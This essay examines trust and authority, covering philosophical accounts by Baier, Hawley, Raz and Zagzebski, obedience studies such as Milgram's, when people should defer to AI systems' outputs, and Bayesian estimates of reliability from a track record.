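# Trust and authority: two ways of relying on an institution or a system, and why trust is usually built from below

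## What trust and authority are

Trust and authority are two reasons people act on things they have not checked themselves. Parents who leave a child with a babysitter trust her, which means they expect her to be able and willing to look after the child. Drivers who keep to a speed limit they think is too low are following an authority, because they accept that the state's limit settles how fast to drive. People often act for both reasons at once. A patient takes a pill partly because this doctor has treated her well before, and partly because doctors know more about medicine than she does.

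Philosophers have written about authority for centuries, mostly in relation to states and their subjects. Trust received less attention. The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), looked for a general account of the morality of trust and found only scattered remarks on trust in God, governments and contracts. A lot has been written since, much of it about where trust comes from. A common answer is that trust builds up through experience and that nobody can create it by decree. This matters in practice when an institution wants people to use an automated system, because the institution can appeal either to its own authority or to the system's record.

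### The basic terms

*Reliance* is the broadest notion. To rely on something is to act on the assumption that it will perform, whatever one feels or believes about it, as a sleeper relies on an alarm clock. According to the philosopher Richard Holton, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, relying on an event requires only planning on it. A person can do that while doubting that the event will happen.

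*Trust* means accepting vulnerability to another party because one expects it to be able and willing to do a given thing. Someone who goes on holiday and leaves a neighbour the key trusts her to water the plants. Most philosophers treat trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do X. The same person might not trust the same neighbour to look after his daughter, an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. Three conditions have to hold. First, the owner must be vulnerable, and he becomes less so the more he relies on *monitoring*, which means checking what the neighbour does at some effort to himself. Second, he must think her competent, so he could not trust a kind neighbour who he expects would overwater the plants. Third, he must think her willing to do the job, however skilled a gardener she is. Baier prefers to say that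 A trusts B with some valued thing, because this wording shows that trust gives B discretion and that the discretion has limits. In her example, a babysitter who decides to repaint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kindly she meant it.

Trust is an attitude of the one who trusts, whereas *trustworthiness* is a property of the trusted party, consisting of competence and willingness in the matter at hand. A neighbour who would water the plants faithfully is trustworthy in that respect even if nobody ever asks her, and people may trust a charming swindler a great deal even though he is not trustworthy.

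Someone has *authority* when others take that person's word as a reason to act or believe, in place of their own assessment. *Practical authority* concerns what to do. When a teacher sets homework, for example, pupils gain a reason to do it. *Epistemic authority* concerns what to believe and rests on superior knowledge, as with a doctor's diagnosis. *Deference* is adopting a judgment or directive because it comes from an authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), most theorists agree that a legitimate practical authority gives its subjects reasons that do not depend on the content of the directive. The pupils' reason comes from who set the homework, so they would still have a reason if the teacher had picked a different exercise.

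*Power* is the ability to make people act, with or without such standing. A robber with a gun has it. Farrell (2004), in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, takes up the political scientist Russell Hardin's point that such a robber knows with such certainty what his victim has an interest in doing that the question of trusting the victim does not arise.

*Legitimacy* can mean either that people believe an authority is rightful or that it actually is, and writers often switch between the two meanings. For the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when its participants believe in it, whether out of respect for tradition, faith in a leader's charisma or confidence in legality. If a man in a reflective vest collects parking fees in a field he does not own, and the drivers believe he is entitled to the money, he has legitimacy in Weber's sense. Most philosophers would deny that he has any, because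 they use the word to mean rightfulness itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) calls these the descriptive and normative concepts of legitimacy. Using the term "perceived legitimacy" for Weber's concept helps avoid confusing the two.

### What separates trust from reliance

Philosophers agree that trust involves reliance but disagree about what else it involves. Baier argues that it also involves counting on other people's goodwill. Suppose a local shop has sold deliberately poisoned food. Customers with nowhere else to go may keep buying there, counting on new security guards to frighten off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's concern for profits. In her view, they still rely on the shop but no longer trust the people around them, and will not do so until they can again count on others to wish them no harm. She distinguishes trust from mere reliance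 by how people react to failure. Kant's neighbours used his regular walks as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never taken responsibility for their timekeeping.

Relying on someone's goodwill seems neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. People seem to trust strangers without supposing that the strangers feel anything for them. And a confidence trickster counts on his victims' goodwill in order to exploit it, but we wouldn't say that he trusts them.

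Hardin explains trust by the trusted person's self-interest, where Baier explains it by goodwill. On Hardin's account of "encapsulated interest" (*Trust and Trustworthiness*, 2002), I trust you because I think you value the continuation of our relationship and so have a reason to take my interests into account. This fits a plumber who hopes for repeat business, but it also covers people whom few would call trustworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them near him as objects of sexual fantasy. He wants the relationship to continue, so he serves most of their interests. If the women learned his reason, they would say they had been wrong to trust him.

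The philosopher Katherine Hawley defines trust without reference to motives. In her commitment account, to trust people to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. Suppose a colleague regularly brings too much lunch and you eat what is left over. You rely on the leftovers, but if one day there are none, you have no complaint. Now suppose you have both come to enjoy eating together, and yesterday she told you what she would bring. If you go hungry, she owes you an apology. Such commitments can be tacit, and can come with a job. Hawley's account also explains *distrust*, which is believing that people have a commitment but not relying on them to meet it. Not relying on people is therefore not enough for distrust. In an example from the University of St Andrews, where Hawley taught, a person who does not count on friends for champagne five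 days a week does not thereby distrust them.

Critics have found cases that the account does not fit. Andrew Kirton describes an enlisted sailor struggling in the water after his ship sank. The rescuers had orders to save the officers first, but the officers were fairly safe on lifeboats, so the sailor trusted the rescuers to ignore those orders. They followed them, and he felt betrayed, although they had honoured their commitment. Jason D'Cruz describes a financier who buys insurance that pays out when borrowers default. The financier believes the borrowers are committed to repaying and does not rely on them to do it, yet it seems wrong to say that he distrusts them.

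Other writers doubt that trust differs deeply from reliance. On what the philosopher Karen Jones calls risk-assessment views, to trust people is to judge the risk of relying on them low enough. In the best-known version, published in 1988 and quoted in *The practice of trust*, the sociologist Diego Gambetta says that calling someone trustworthy means that the probability of helpful, or at least harmless, behaviour is high enough for us to consider cooperating. Jones objects that this erases the line between trusting a person and relying on a clock, but her objection will persuade only those who already think the line important. The philosopher Paul Faulkner accepts both uses of the word. He defines predictive trust as relying on people and predicting that they will come through, which warrants disappointment if they don't. Affective trust adds the expectation that they ought to come through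 and will do so for that reason, and only this kind of trust can be betrayed.

These accounts differ on what experience can prove. On Gambetta's view, a thousand safe purchases are a case for trust because they raise the probability that the next one will be safe. On Baier's view, they prove little until one can rule out that the guards kept the purchases safe. On Hawley's view, which falls between the two, the record matters, but so does whether anyone committed to producing it. Her account also handles officials and strangers in a role better than Baier's does, since a bus driver, for example, can have a commitment to the route without needing to feel anything for the passengers.

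### Four differences between trust and authority

Trust rests on the expectation that the trusted party can and will do what it is relied on to do. Authority rests on a standing to give directives, and theorists dispute what confers that standing. John Locke pointed to the consent of the governed, while David Hume thought the public benefits of obedience were enough. For Joseph Raz, authority depends on whether following its directives helps people act better on the reasons they already have. On all three views, a directive can bind people who don't have a good opinion of the official who issued it.

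Trust and authority also make different demands on a person's judgment. Someone who trusts has judged, or simply felt, that the other party will perform, and leaves the details to them. Trust does not easily survive constant checking. If A trusts B to drive straight home and then secretly follows B's car, A seems to have stopped trusting B, though taking out extra insurance on the car would not damage that trust. Authority asks people to set aside their own view of what to do, at least within its range. A manager's instruction can displace an employee's opinion that another task would be more efficient, but it may not displace the employee's belief that the assigned task is dangerous. Authority can tolerate inspection and private disagreement, because a state needs only that people conform, whatever their motives.

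A person can stop trusting alone and at once, often without deciding to. People also cannot simply will themselves to expect good performance without any sign of it, so trust is hard to produce on purpose. Leaving an authority is harder to do alone. Hume argued that people who merely stay in a country have not thereby consented to its government, and compared them to a man carried aboard a ship against his will, who must obey the captain or jump into a stormy sea. That man could lose all confidence in the captain and still be under his command. Authority usually ends when the office or its powers change, or when so many people stop complying that the commands no longer have effect. Consent theorists would give the individual more say, since they hold that nobody comes under an authority without agreeing to it.

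When someone breaks another person's trust, the person who trusted them typically feels betrayed and then withdraws from the relationship. When an authority errs, people tend to appeal the decision, campaign against it or disobey. They may think a court's ruling was wrong and still accept the court. Authority can also fail because the subject disobeys, which has no close parallel in trust, and the authority responds with penalties. The political theorist Leslie Green treats the threat of such penalties as a reserve motive for obeying when authoritative guidance has failed.

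Trust and authority can exist without each other. A shop owner who thinks the tax office is careless and hostile to small firms still files her return on time, and keeps copies of everything in case of a dispute. She accepts the office's authority, or at least yields to its power, but does not trust it. One may also confide troubles to a close friend who has no right to give instructions, and as Baier observes, a friend who stepped in uninvited to fix the problem would be interfering. A good family doctor has both trust and authority, though the authority concerns what to believe. The diagnosis is a reason for the patient to think he is ill, but he may still refuse the treatment. A patient can also accept that a surgeon knows far more than he does without trusting that surgeon, who earns a fee for each operation, to tell him when surgery is unnecessary.

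### Whether people can trust institutions and machines

If trust requires goodwill or commitment, it is unclear whether people can trust a tax office or a computer. Jones held in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents with wills. She interpreted "wills" broadly enough to include firms and government bodies, and she allowed for artificial agents.

In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017), Hawley tentatively concludes that we can assess public institutions as reliable or unreliable without a separate concept of trustworthiness. We need that concept for individuals, she argues, because they have no general duty to be reliable. The noise of children let into the yard next door at midday reminds Hawley to take lunch, but the headteacher wrongs nobody by keeping them in. Public institutions are different because we can demand that they be reliable in whatever matters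 to us. People angry at a misleading official report can properly blame the individuals who produced it, even if nobody knows their names. Hawley compares an organisation's statement to a reading from a complex machine, whose designers, operators and maintainers are responsible for its accuracy even if no one is asserting what it displays.

*Trusting groups* (Bennett 2023) replies with the example of a corrupt politician who relies on weak courts to escape punishment. The politician plainly does not trust the courts, so the distinction between trust and reliance applies to institutions after all. Bennett agrees with Hawley that anger is poor evidence here, since the public fury at BP after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill might be closer to anger at a broken machine than to indignation at a person. He bases his argument on commitments instead. Someone worried about a factory's waste water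 can test the water, read the data the company filed with the regulator, or take the company's public word that it is careful. If she takes its word, the company can mislead her in a way it could not if she tested the water, and a notion of trust helps to describe that risk. *Political Trust, Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019) likewise argues that political trust has the value people ascribe to it only if it involves relying on commitments.

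Bennett's argument is the stronger one for institutions that make public commitments and can organise themselves to keep them. It does not apply to an alarm clock, because any commitment there is the manufacturer's. Whether it applies to AI systems is unsettled, but a thin definition of trust leaves that question open. Under this definition, people trust an institution or a machine when they accept vulnerability to it because they expect it to be able to do a task and disposed to do it as its users need. Calling a machine "willing" refers only to that disposition and does not imply feelings. Only people can betray someone in the full sense. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches how reliable the trusted party is at the task.

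### Trust from below and trust from above

*Trust from below* comes from people's own dealings with a person, institution or system, and from what they hear about other people's. A diner trusts a restaurant's kitchen because she has eaten there for years, or because her sister has. *Trust from above* is what an institution tries to create through mandate, certification, law or its own conduct. The hygiene certificate in the restaurant window is meant to create this kind of trust.

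The claim to test is that trust is typically built from below. The argument for it is that trusting a party means expecting it to be competent and willing, and people learn whether it is by dealing with it. An order to trust does not make the party any more competent or willing. It may get people to rely on the party, as the tax office gets the shop owner to file a return, without changing what they expect of it.

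Some familiar cases don't fit the claim well. Infants trust their mothers before they have any record to go on. Parents lend the car to a teenager they do not yet believe is responsible, hoping that being trusted will make him responsible. And few citizens deal closely enough with a central bank or a food regulator to judge it. Alfano and Huijts, in *Trust in Institutions and Governance* (2020), point out that what sustains trust between two people, or in a small community, is often missing at the scale of a large institution, so trust there needs new or modified mechanisms.

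The two sources can also overlap. A judge who hears both parties out follows a procedure that the institution designed, but a litigant who comes to trust the court as a result has learned that trust from a personal dealing, so the case counts for both sides. A clearer test is a person who has had no dealings and heard no reports. Trust has come from above if a mandate or a certificate alone leads that person to expect good performance and, because of that expectation, to accept a vulnerability he could have avoided.

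## How authority works: letting another's judgment replace one's own

A driver who keeps to a speed limit she thinks too low acts against her own opinion, and it is not obvious why that is reasonable. *The Problem of Authority*, by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, asks what could justify people subjecting their will to someone else's. Raz's answer, the most influential one, is the *service conception*, which holds that authorities serve people by helping them act better on their own reasons.

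### Raz's arbitrator

Suppose two partners are closing their shop and cannot agree how to divide the stock. One put in more money, and the other worked longer hours. They ask an arbitrator to decide, and she gives 60 per cent to the partner who put in more money. According to Raz's *dependence thesis*, an authority should base its directives mainly on reasons that already apply to the people concerned. The arbitrator should therefore consider the money and the hours, and ignore which partner might hire her again.

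According to Raz's *pre-emption thesis*, an authority's verdict replaces one's own reasons instead of being weighed with them. The partner who gets 40 per cent may not hold back some of the stock on the ground that he worked longer hours. The arbitrator has already counted those hours, so he would be counting them twice. For Raz, the award gives him both a reason to hand over the stock and an *exclusionary reason*, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, notes that Raz likens this to the legal rule that the parties to a case cannot reopen it after a court has ruled. The exclusion has limits. The award does not stop the partner from taking a sick child to hospital on delivery day, because nobody asked the arbitrator to consider that. He may also go on thinking the award unfair.

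Neither thesis explains why the partners should obey. *Raz and argument from authority part one* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2013) points out that in this case the reason is their agreement to arbitrate. Most people never agreed to obey their government, so Raz offers a justification that does not need consent. According to his *normal justification thesis*, an official or expert has authority over people if those people would probably comply better with the reasons that apply to them by accepting the directives as binding than by trying to act on those reasons directly. He compares this to advice. A man might follow a friend's advice to spare her feelings, but the normal reason for following advice is that it is likely to be good.

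Placani gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member may have no view on inflatable slides, but she wants the club to run well, and the board can judge better than she can what that takes. So she does better by following its rules than by deciding each case herself. Raz adds an *independence condition*, which requires that getting the matter right be more important than deciding it for oneself. A woman might choose a better husband by obeying her aunt, for example, and still have good reason to choose for herself.

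### Whether better judgment gives a right to rule

The philosopher Kenneth Himma thinks that Raz's test, the normal justification thesis, shows much less than it seems to. *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me* (Himma 2007) begins with a doctor who tells him to eat more vegetables. She knows more about health than he does, so by Raz's test he should let her directive replace his own judgment. But Himma argues that he could get the same benefit by giving her opinion great weight while keeping the right to decide. Giving up that right is a loss, so nobody should do it without gaining something in return. He points to patients with cancer or AIDS who check their doctors' advice against the latest research, which is sensible because a general practitioner cannot keep up with every disease.

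Himma makes an exception for people who know that they cannot evaluate the advice. If they try to weigh it, they may reject a treatment they need, so they may do best to let the doctor's judgment replace theirs. He thinks this is unusual among reasonably competent adults but admits that only evidence could settle how unusual it is. The concession is a large one, because most patients cannot read a scan and most people cannot judge whether a bridge is safe. If they tried to give an expert's opinion "great weight", they would have almost nothing of their own to weigh it against.

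Himma's more damaging objection concerns duty. If someone always directed people to do exactly what morality requires, they ought to do what she directs, but only because morality already required it. Her directives would add nothing to that duty. Raz would answer that authorities do create new reasons when people need to coordinate. Nobody has a reason to drive on the right in particular until there is a rule, and then everyone does. Himma replies that a driver on the wrong side does wrong because he endangers people who are following the rule, and that the rule's source matters only because others can be expected to follow it.

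Being right does not confer a right to punish, either. If a neighbour's teenage daughter steals from you, she has wronged you, but the right to punish her normally belongs to her parents. Himma imagines two countries to test whether good judgment could give a government that right. The officials of Coercia make no mistakes about what people have reason to do, and their laws require exactly that. They also regard their subjects as an inferior race and never listen to them, and the subjects would overthrow them if they could. In Consentia, the officials judge no better than anyone else, but citizens elect them and can remove them, and the officials consult people before important decisions. By the normal justification thesis, Coercia's government is legitimate, meaning it has a right to rule. The thesis does not settle whether Consentia's is. Himma thinks most of us would consider Consentia's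 government legitimate and Coercia's illegitimate. He adds that the thesis places no limit on penalties, so a government with wise parking rules could enforce them by execution. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* likewise argues that Raz's test does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate.

Raz has replies to some of these objections. He denies that people have a general duty to obey the law, even in a reasonably just state, because states claim more authority than his test would give them. He also allows that his conditions are not always enough for legitimacy and that other moral considerations may count. A defender could add that Coercia fails the independence condition, because it matters that people govern themselves even if they do it badly. These replies answer the Coercia objection, but whoever makes them must accept that good judgment alone does not give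 anyone a right to rule. The theory still supports the narrower claim that if an official or expert reliably judges better than you do, you often have good reason to follow them, whether or not anyone may force you to.

People can defer to a better judge only if they can tell who judges better. Raz makes this a condition of authority. People must be able to find out, by reasonable inquiry, that the authority passes his tests, because otherwise their obedience is haphazard. Placani doubts that they can. She argues in part that people can act on an assumption without believing it, so Raz's tests might justify treating an authority as if it were legitimate without showing that it is. This seems her weakest point. If legitimacy largely consists in passing the tests, then evidence that an authority passes them is evidence that it is legitimate. That evidence would be insufficient only where further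 moral conditions apply.

Her other doubts are harder to answer. Suppose a yacht club member cares about having a say in how the marina is run. Nobody can tell her how much better the rules would have to be to make up for losing that say, and Raz concedes that in such cases it may be undetermined whether she is subject to the authority. Raz also does not explain how people can know what they have most reason to do. They seem to need this knowledge to check whether an authority helps them do it. Perhaps they need not know, since an authority is meant to be better placed to find out, but Placani answers that they still need some test of its success, or they could never criticise it for failing.

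This problem is more serious for some kinds of question than for others. Sailors can check a harbour master's order to stay in port against the next day's weather. The results of a pension reform may take forty years to appear, and people will then disagree about what counts as success. A sailor can stay in port today without arguing and, at the end of the season, review how often the harbour master was right. This answers a complaint, also cited by Placani, that Raz asks people both to keep assessing an authority and to stop considering the reasons for its directives.

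### Why people obey in practice

Max Weber thought people accept a regime on three grounds, which differ in what people obey. Under traditional authority, they obey a person whom custom has put in charge, such as a village elder or a hereditary king. Under legal authority, they obey rules and the offices those rules create, so a retired tax inspector can no longer demand anyone's accounts. Under charismatic authority, they obey a prophet or war hero because they believe he has exceptional gifts. Charismatic leaders depend most on results, and Weber observed that one whose promised victories or miracles keep failing to appear will probably lose his following. A mediocre king may reign for decades because his subjects never made his rule conditional on how well he performed.

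In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram tested in a laboratory how far people will follow an authority. He recruited 40 men for what he told them was a study of memory at Yale University. Each man believed that a draw had made him the "teacher" and another volunteer the "learner", but the learner was working for Milgram. The learner sat strapped to a chair in the next room and had to remember pairs of words. For each mistake, the teacher was to give him a shock by pressing the next of 30 switches, marked from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks weren't real. The learner pounded on the wall at 300 volts and again at 315, and after that he gave no more answers. If a teacher hesitated, an experimenter in a grey coat used up to four set phrases to urge him on, from "Please continue" to telling him that he had no other choice.

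All 40 men went to 300 volts, and 26 of them (65 per cent) went on to 450. Many sweated, trembled or protested. Milgram had described the procedure to Yale students, who expected about one person in a hundred to go that far. In later versions he changed one feature at a time. The share who went to 450 volts fell to 40 per cent when the learner was in the same room and to about 20 per cent when the experimenter gave his instructions by telephone. When two experimenters disagreed about whether to go on, nobody continued to the end.

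Milgram thought that the men had come to see themselves as instruments of someone else's will and no longer felt responsible. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher have since proposed that the men identified with the scientific project and kept going because they believed that the research was worthwhile and that the experimenter represented it. This would explain why the men stopped obeying when two experimenters disagreed, since they could no longer tell what the research required. It also fits a partial replication that Jerry Burger published in 2009, in which every participant who heard the fourth phrase, the one most like a plain order, refused to go on. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because anyone who heard the fourth phrase had already resisted the other three. The historian Gina Perry has also found signs in Milgram's archive that many participants suspected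 the shocks were fake. Still, if Haslam and Reicher are even partly right, the experiments measured trust as well as obedience, because the men were relying on a university not to let anyone come to serious harm.

Knowing more about the task seems to make people less obedient. In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling had a stranger telephone hospital nurses, pose as a doctor and tell them to give a patient 20 milligrams of an unfamiliar drug. The label listed a maximum dose of 10 milligrams, and hospital rules forbade taking such orders by phone. Of 22 nurses, 21 were about to give the dose when someone stopped them. In a 1977 study by Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson, nurses received a similar order for a drug they knew well and could talk to colleagues first. Only 2 of 18 were prepared to carry it out. The nurses in Hofling's study had no experience with the drug to weigh against the doctor's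 order.

### Deferring about what to believe

In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski extends Raz's theory from what to do to what to believe. She starts from the fact that people have to trust their own minds, because they cannot check whether their minds are reliable without using them. Other people have minds of the same sort, so consistency requires treating another person's belief as at least some reason to share it, and a stronger one if they have thought carefully. Zagzebski argues that when we have carefully judged that someone is more likely than we are to get a given matter right, the fact that that person believes something about it should replace our own reasons for and against believing it.

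Zagzebski does not think that letting an authority's judgment replace one's own conflicts with intellectual independence, because each person has to judge for herself whom to believe. An authority does not have to issue commands. A satellite navigation device can be an authority for a driver, although she agrees with a critic that authority is stronger between people, where one knowingly submits to the other.

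She offers two ways to justify such an authority. I can judge that believing what the authority believes is more likely to give me the truth than working it out for myself, or that beliefs taken from the authority are more likely to survive my own later reflection. She uses the second for religious communities, where the truth of a teaching is hard to check. It is a much weaker safeguard, because a community can also shape how its members reflect. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that pre-emption can trap people in corrupt communities by leaving them unable to reassess authorities they have been brought up to trust. Zagzebski accepts a related worry about institutions, that the people who hold power tend to lead the reflection and have an interest in keeping their power. She relies on dissenters and outside criticism to correct this.

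The main argument for pre-emption is that it can improve accuracy. In Raz's example, an investor has an adviser with a better track record than his own at buying and selling shares. If he follows her advice except when he feels strongly that she is wrong, he will probably make more money than he would alone, but less than if he followed her every time.

Others defend a *total-evidence view*, on which an authority's opinion is weighty evidence to be combined with one's own. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) lists Lackey, Christoph Jäger and Katherine Dormandy among its proponents. They point out that even the best expert is fallible and may not have considered everything a layperson knows. For example, a patient may remember a drug reaction that isn't in his medical file. Jäger and Dormandy also object to cutting people off from their own grounds for a belief. A patient who drops his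 reasons and adopts only the doctor's conclusion may end up with a true belief that he understands less well than the one he gave up.

A worked example shows where the two sides disagree. A junior doctor sorts moles into harmless and dangerous and is right 70 per cent of the time. A consultant is right 90 per cent of the time. Assume that both kinds of mole are equally common and that each doctor is equally accurate with both. Assume also that their errors are independent, so the consultant is no more likely to misjudge a mole the junior doctor got wrong than one the junior doctor got right. For 100 moles, the average results would be as follows.

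| | Consultant right | Consultant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Junior doctor right | 63 | 7 |
| Junior doctor wrong | 27 | 3 |

If the junior doctor always defers to the consultant, she judges 90 of the 100 moles correctly. Now suppose that she weighs both opinions. The two doctors agree on 66 moles and are right on 63 of them, or about 95 per cent. They disagree on the other 34, and the consultant is right on 27 of those, or about 79 per cent. Because the consultant is more likely to be right even when they disagree, weighing the opinions correctly leads to the consultant's verdict every time and gives the same 90 per cent.

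The track-record argument is therefore right that someone in the junior doctor's position gains no accuracy by weighing the consultant's judgment against her own, and she can lose a lot by doing it badly. If she overrules the consultant in half of their disagreements, chosen at random, her accuracy falls from 90 to 80 per cent. People who overrate their own judgment would do better to always defer.

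Yet pure pre-emption discards useful information. A junior doctor who replaces her own opinion with the consultant's should be 90 per cent confident about every mole. If she keeps both opinions in mind, she can be 95 per cent confident about the moles on which they agree, but only 79 per cent confident about the 34 on which they disagree. If there is a more accurate but expensive test, she can send those 34 for it.

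Zagzebski discusses an objection by the philosopher Arnon Keren. An investor can only sell a share or keep it, but someone forming a belief can also suspend judgment. Keren argues that we may do better to suspend judgment in some cases where we disagree with the expert. Zagzebski replies that the expert can suspend judgment too, so we should follow the expert in suspending judgment as well as in believing. She allows that someone who cares more about avoiding error than about finding the truth might reasonably suspend judgment more often.

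The example favours Keren. Suppose a true belief scores 1 point, a false belief loses 5, and suspending judgment scores 0. Over 100 moles, always deferring scores 90 − 50 = 40, while deferring when the doctors agree and suspending when they don't scores 63 − 15 = 48. The consultant cannot pick out those cases for the junior doctor unless she knows which moles they disagree about. If a false belief loses only 2 points, always deferring does better. The choice therefore depends on how bad an error is, and an error about a mole is worse than one in a pub quiz.

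Everything so far assumes independent errors. Suppose instead that the consultant correctly diagnoses every mole that the junior doctor does, plus 20 others. They then agree on 80 moles and are right about 70 of them, or 87.5 per cent. When they disagree, the consultant is always right, so disagreement is now a reason to be more confident in the consultant. Now suppose that three junior doctors with independent errors all disagree with the consultant. If each is right 70 per cent of the time, the chance that the consultant is right drops to about 41 per cent, and it would be a mistake to defer. Anyone who uses the total-evidence view needs to know both how often people are right and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

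The total-evidence view is correct in principle, because one can always give one's own opinion as little weight as it deserves. But pre-emption may still be the better policy for someone who cannot tell how much that is. Some philosophers doubt that people can pre-empt at all, since people cannot forget reasons at will, and Zagzebski agrees that psychologists should study the question. People can still decide not to act on a reason they remember, so pre-emption is easier for actions, where Raz first proposed it, than for beliefs.

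### When the authority is an AI system

The same dispute has arisen over artificial intelligence. In October 2025, Lange asked when people should defer to an AI system's outputs over human judgment. Some philosophers hold that an authority on what to believe must itself have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them, which would rule out many machines. Lange thinks this condition is mistaken, because some systems already fill the role. In his view, a system qualifies as an *artificial epistemic authority* if it is reliable in a given domain and better placed than its user to get things right.

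The case for pre-emption looks stronger with AI systems than with human experts. In a narrow domain, a system may be more accurate than any human expert. It does not get tired, and its makers can improve it much faster than a person builds up expertise. Lange adds that AI systems are free of social and economic pressures. A program has no career to protect, but the firm that sells it may have a strong interest in what it recommends.

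Lange nevertheless rejects pre-emption, arguing that three familiar objections to it become more serious with AI:

- **Uncritical deference.** An expert may not have considered everything the layperson knows. Users of an AI system with an excellent record are likely to assume that it has, and because they cannot follow how it reaches its outputs, they have little chance of noticing what it left out.
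- **Entrenchment.** People can become stuck with a bad authority. Members of a misguided community may notice a leader's contradictions or hesitation. An AI system may lack such warning signs while also selecting much of the information its users see, so they have less to compare it with.
- **Loss of one's own grounds.** A doctor who gives up her reasoning for a colleague's can usually reconstruct some of his. If she gives it up for a bare output, she has nothing to put in its place.

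The objections apply to some systems more than others. They fit an image classifier that returns only a label. Chatbots give reasons and express doubt, which users can examine, although the stated reasons may not match how the system reached its answer. Entrenchment is a danger mainly where one system both answers people's questions and chooses what they read.

Lange proposes that users should defer by default but withhold or reconsider deference under any of four conditions. A hospital system that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays can illustrate them. First, the question may lie outside the domain in which the system was validated, such as when the patient is a baby and the system was tested on adults. Second, there may be evidence of bias or recurring errors, such as often missing pneumonia in patients with pacemakers. Third, a comparably reliable human or AI system may disagree. Fourth,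 the user may have reasons that the system plausibly did not consider, such as a trip abroad that the patient has just mentioned.

These conditions could serve hospitals as a checklist, but they fall short of a total-evidence view. If an AI system took the consultant's place in the example of the moles, the junior doctor's disagreement would trigger none of the conditions, because she is not comparably reliable and has looked at the same mole. She would defer and lose the information that this case is less certain than most. Lange says that users should fold the output into their own reasoning, but to do that consistently, they would have to adjust their confidence even when they accept the output.

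Specialists who always defer may also lose the skill they would need to notice a failure, which Lange argues is a practical reason for human oversight, apart from any moral one. He expects few current systems to meet his standard, which requires accuracy, continuing checks on reliability, and some way for users to detect when one of the four conditions applies. He thinks narrow medical imaging tools come close when they have passed rigorous clinical validation and give clinicians a way to question odd results.

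### What a claim to authority rests on

To justify following an authority one hasn't agreed to, Raz, Zagzebski and Lange all appeal to how well people do by following it. A harbour master needs evidence of this beyond her uniform, either past orders that turned out well or a qualification from people who have seen how those they qualify perform. Some authority has a different basis. The two shop partners agreed to arbitrate, and citizens may accept an election because it gave everyone a say. But when the reason to follow someone is that they judge better, that reason comes from a track record, much as trust often does. How people should update on successes and failures matters for both authority of this kind and trust.

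People who defer also need a record of their own judgments, because to know that they do better by deferring, they need some idea of how they would have done alone. The junior doctor knows that she is right about 70 per cent of moles only because she has written down her own verdict before looking at the consultant's. If she stops doing that, in a few years she will not know whether the gap between her accuracy and the consultant's has widened or closed.

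## How experience turns into trust

Whether to trust someone depends on how much there is to lose as well as on the number of past successes. In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, the sociologist James Coleman retells the story of a Norwegian shipowner who telephoned the London merchant bank Hambros on a Friday afternoon. A shipyard in Amsterdam would not release his ship until it was paid £200,000, and a weekend's delay would cost him at least £20,000. The manager who took the call had a Dutch bank pay the yard within minutes. With no contract, he relied only on his belief that the shipowner could and would repay the money.

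### Trust as a bet

Coleman treats the manager's decision as a bet. Let p be the chance that the other party performs, G what the truster gains in that case, and L what the truster loses otherwise, both compared with not trusting at all. The average result of trusting is pG − (1 − p)L. This is positive, and trusting is a good bet, when

p > L / (L + G)

If Hambros expected to earn 1 per cent of the loan in interest and later business, the manager had to be just over 99 per cent sure of repayment. Coleman also describes a farmer who baled a stranger's hay before the rain came and asked only for the cost of the fuel, trusting that the stranger would help him some day. Suppose the farmer gave up one afternoon and the stranger's help would be worth two. He then stood to gain an afternoon or lose one, so the trust was justified if the chance of getting that help was above 50 per cent.

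People who trust someone may have more to lose than money. *How to explain risky choices in trust games* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2011) describes an experiment by Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser in which people could keep $10 or take a gamble that paid either $15 or $8. Here L is $2 and G is $5, so someone interested only in average winnings would gamble if the chance of getting $15 was above 29 per cent. On average, people wanted a chance of at least 37 per cent when a lottery decided the result, and 54 per cent when another person did. By the formula, they acted as if being let down by a person cost nearly $3 more than losing the same bet to luck. Bohnet and Zeckhauser call this *betrayal aversion*. A later study only partly replicated the result, but *Improving Outcomes in the Trust Game* (Bohnet, Herrmann and colleagues, 2017) reports that earlier work found betrayal aversion in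 eight countries, including Brazil, China and Oman.

The formula also implies that people may reasonably go ahead without better evidence if someone reduces what they could lose. Bohnet and colleagues gave players five extra points, which they could use either to insure themselves against betrayal or to offer their partner a bonus for honouring their trust. About two-thirds chose insurance, which cut L to zero and let them rely on their partner with hardly any need to trust him. But partners were three times as likely to honour trust when a player offered the bonus as when she bought insurance, perhaps because insurance signalled doubt about them.

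### Estimating reliability from a record

Of the three quantities, p is often the hardest to know. A simple way to estimate it from a track record starts with a *flat prior*, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each success then shifts weight towards higher values, and each failure towards lower ones. After s successes and f failures, the weight on each value is proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^f. Statisticians call this curve a Beta distribution, and its average serves as the estimate of p:

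(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

A stranger with no record starts at 1/2. One success raises the estimate to 2/3, and nine in a row raise it to 10/11, or 91 per cent. Combining this estimate with the threshold gives the rule to trust when (s + 1)/(f + 1) is greater than L/G. The table shows how many successes that takes.

| Loss compared with gain | p must exceed | Successes needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
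|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 9 times | 90% | 9 | 18 | 27 |
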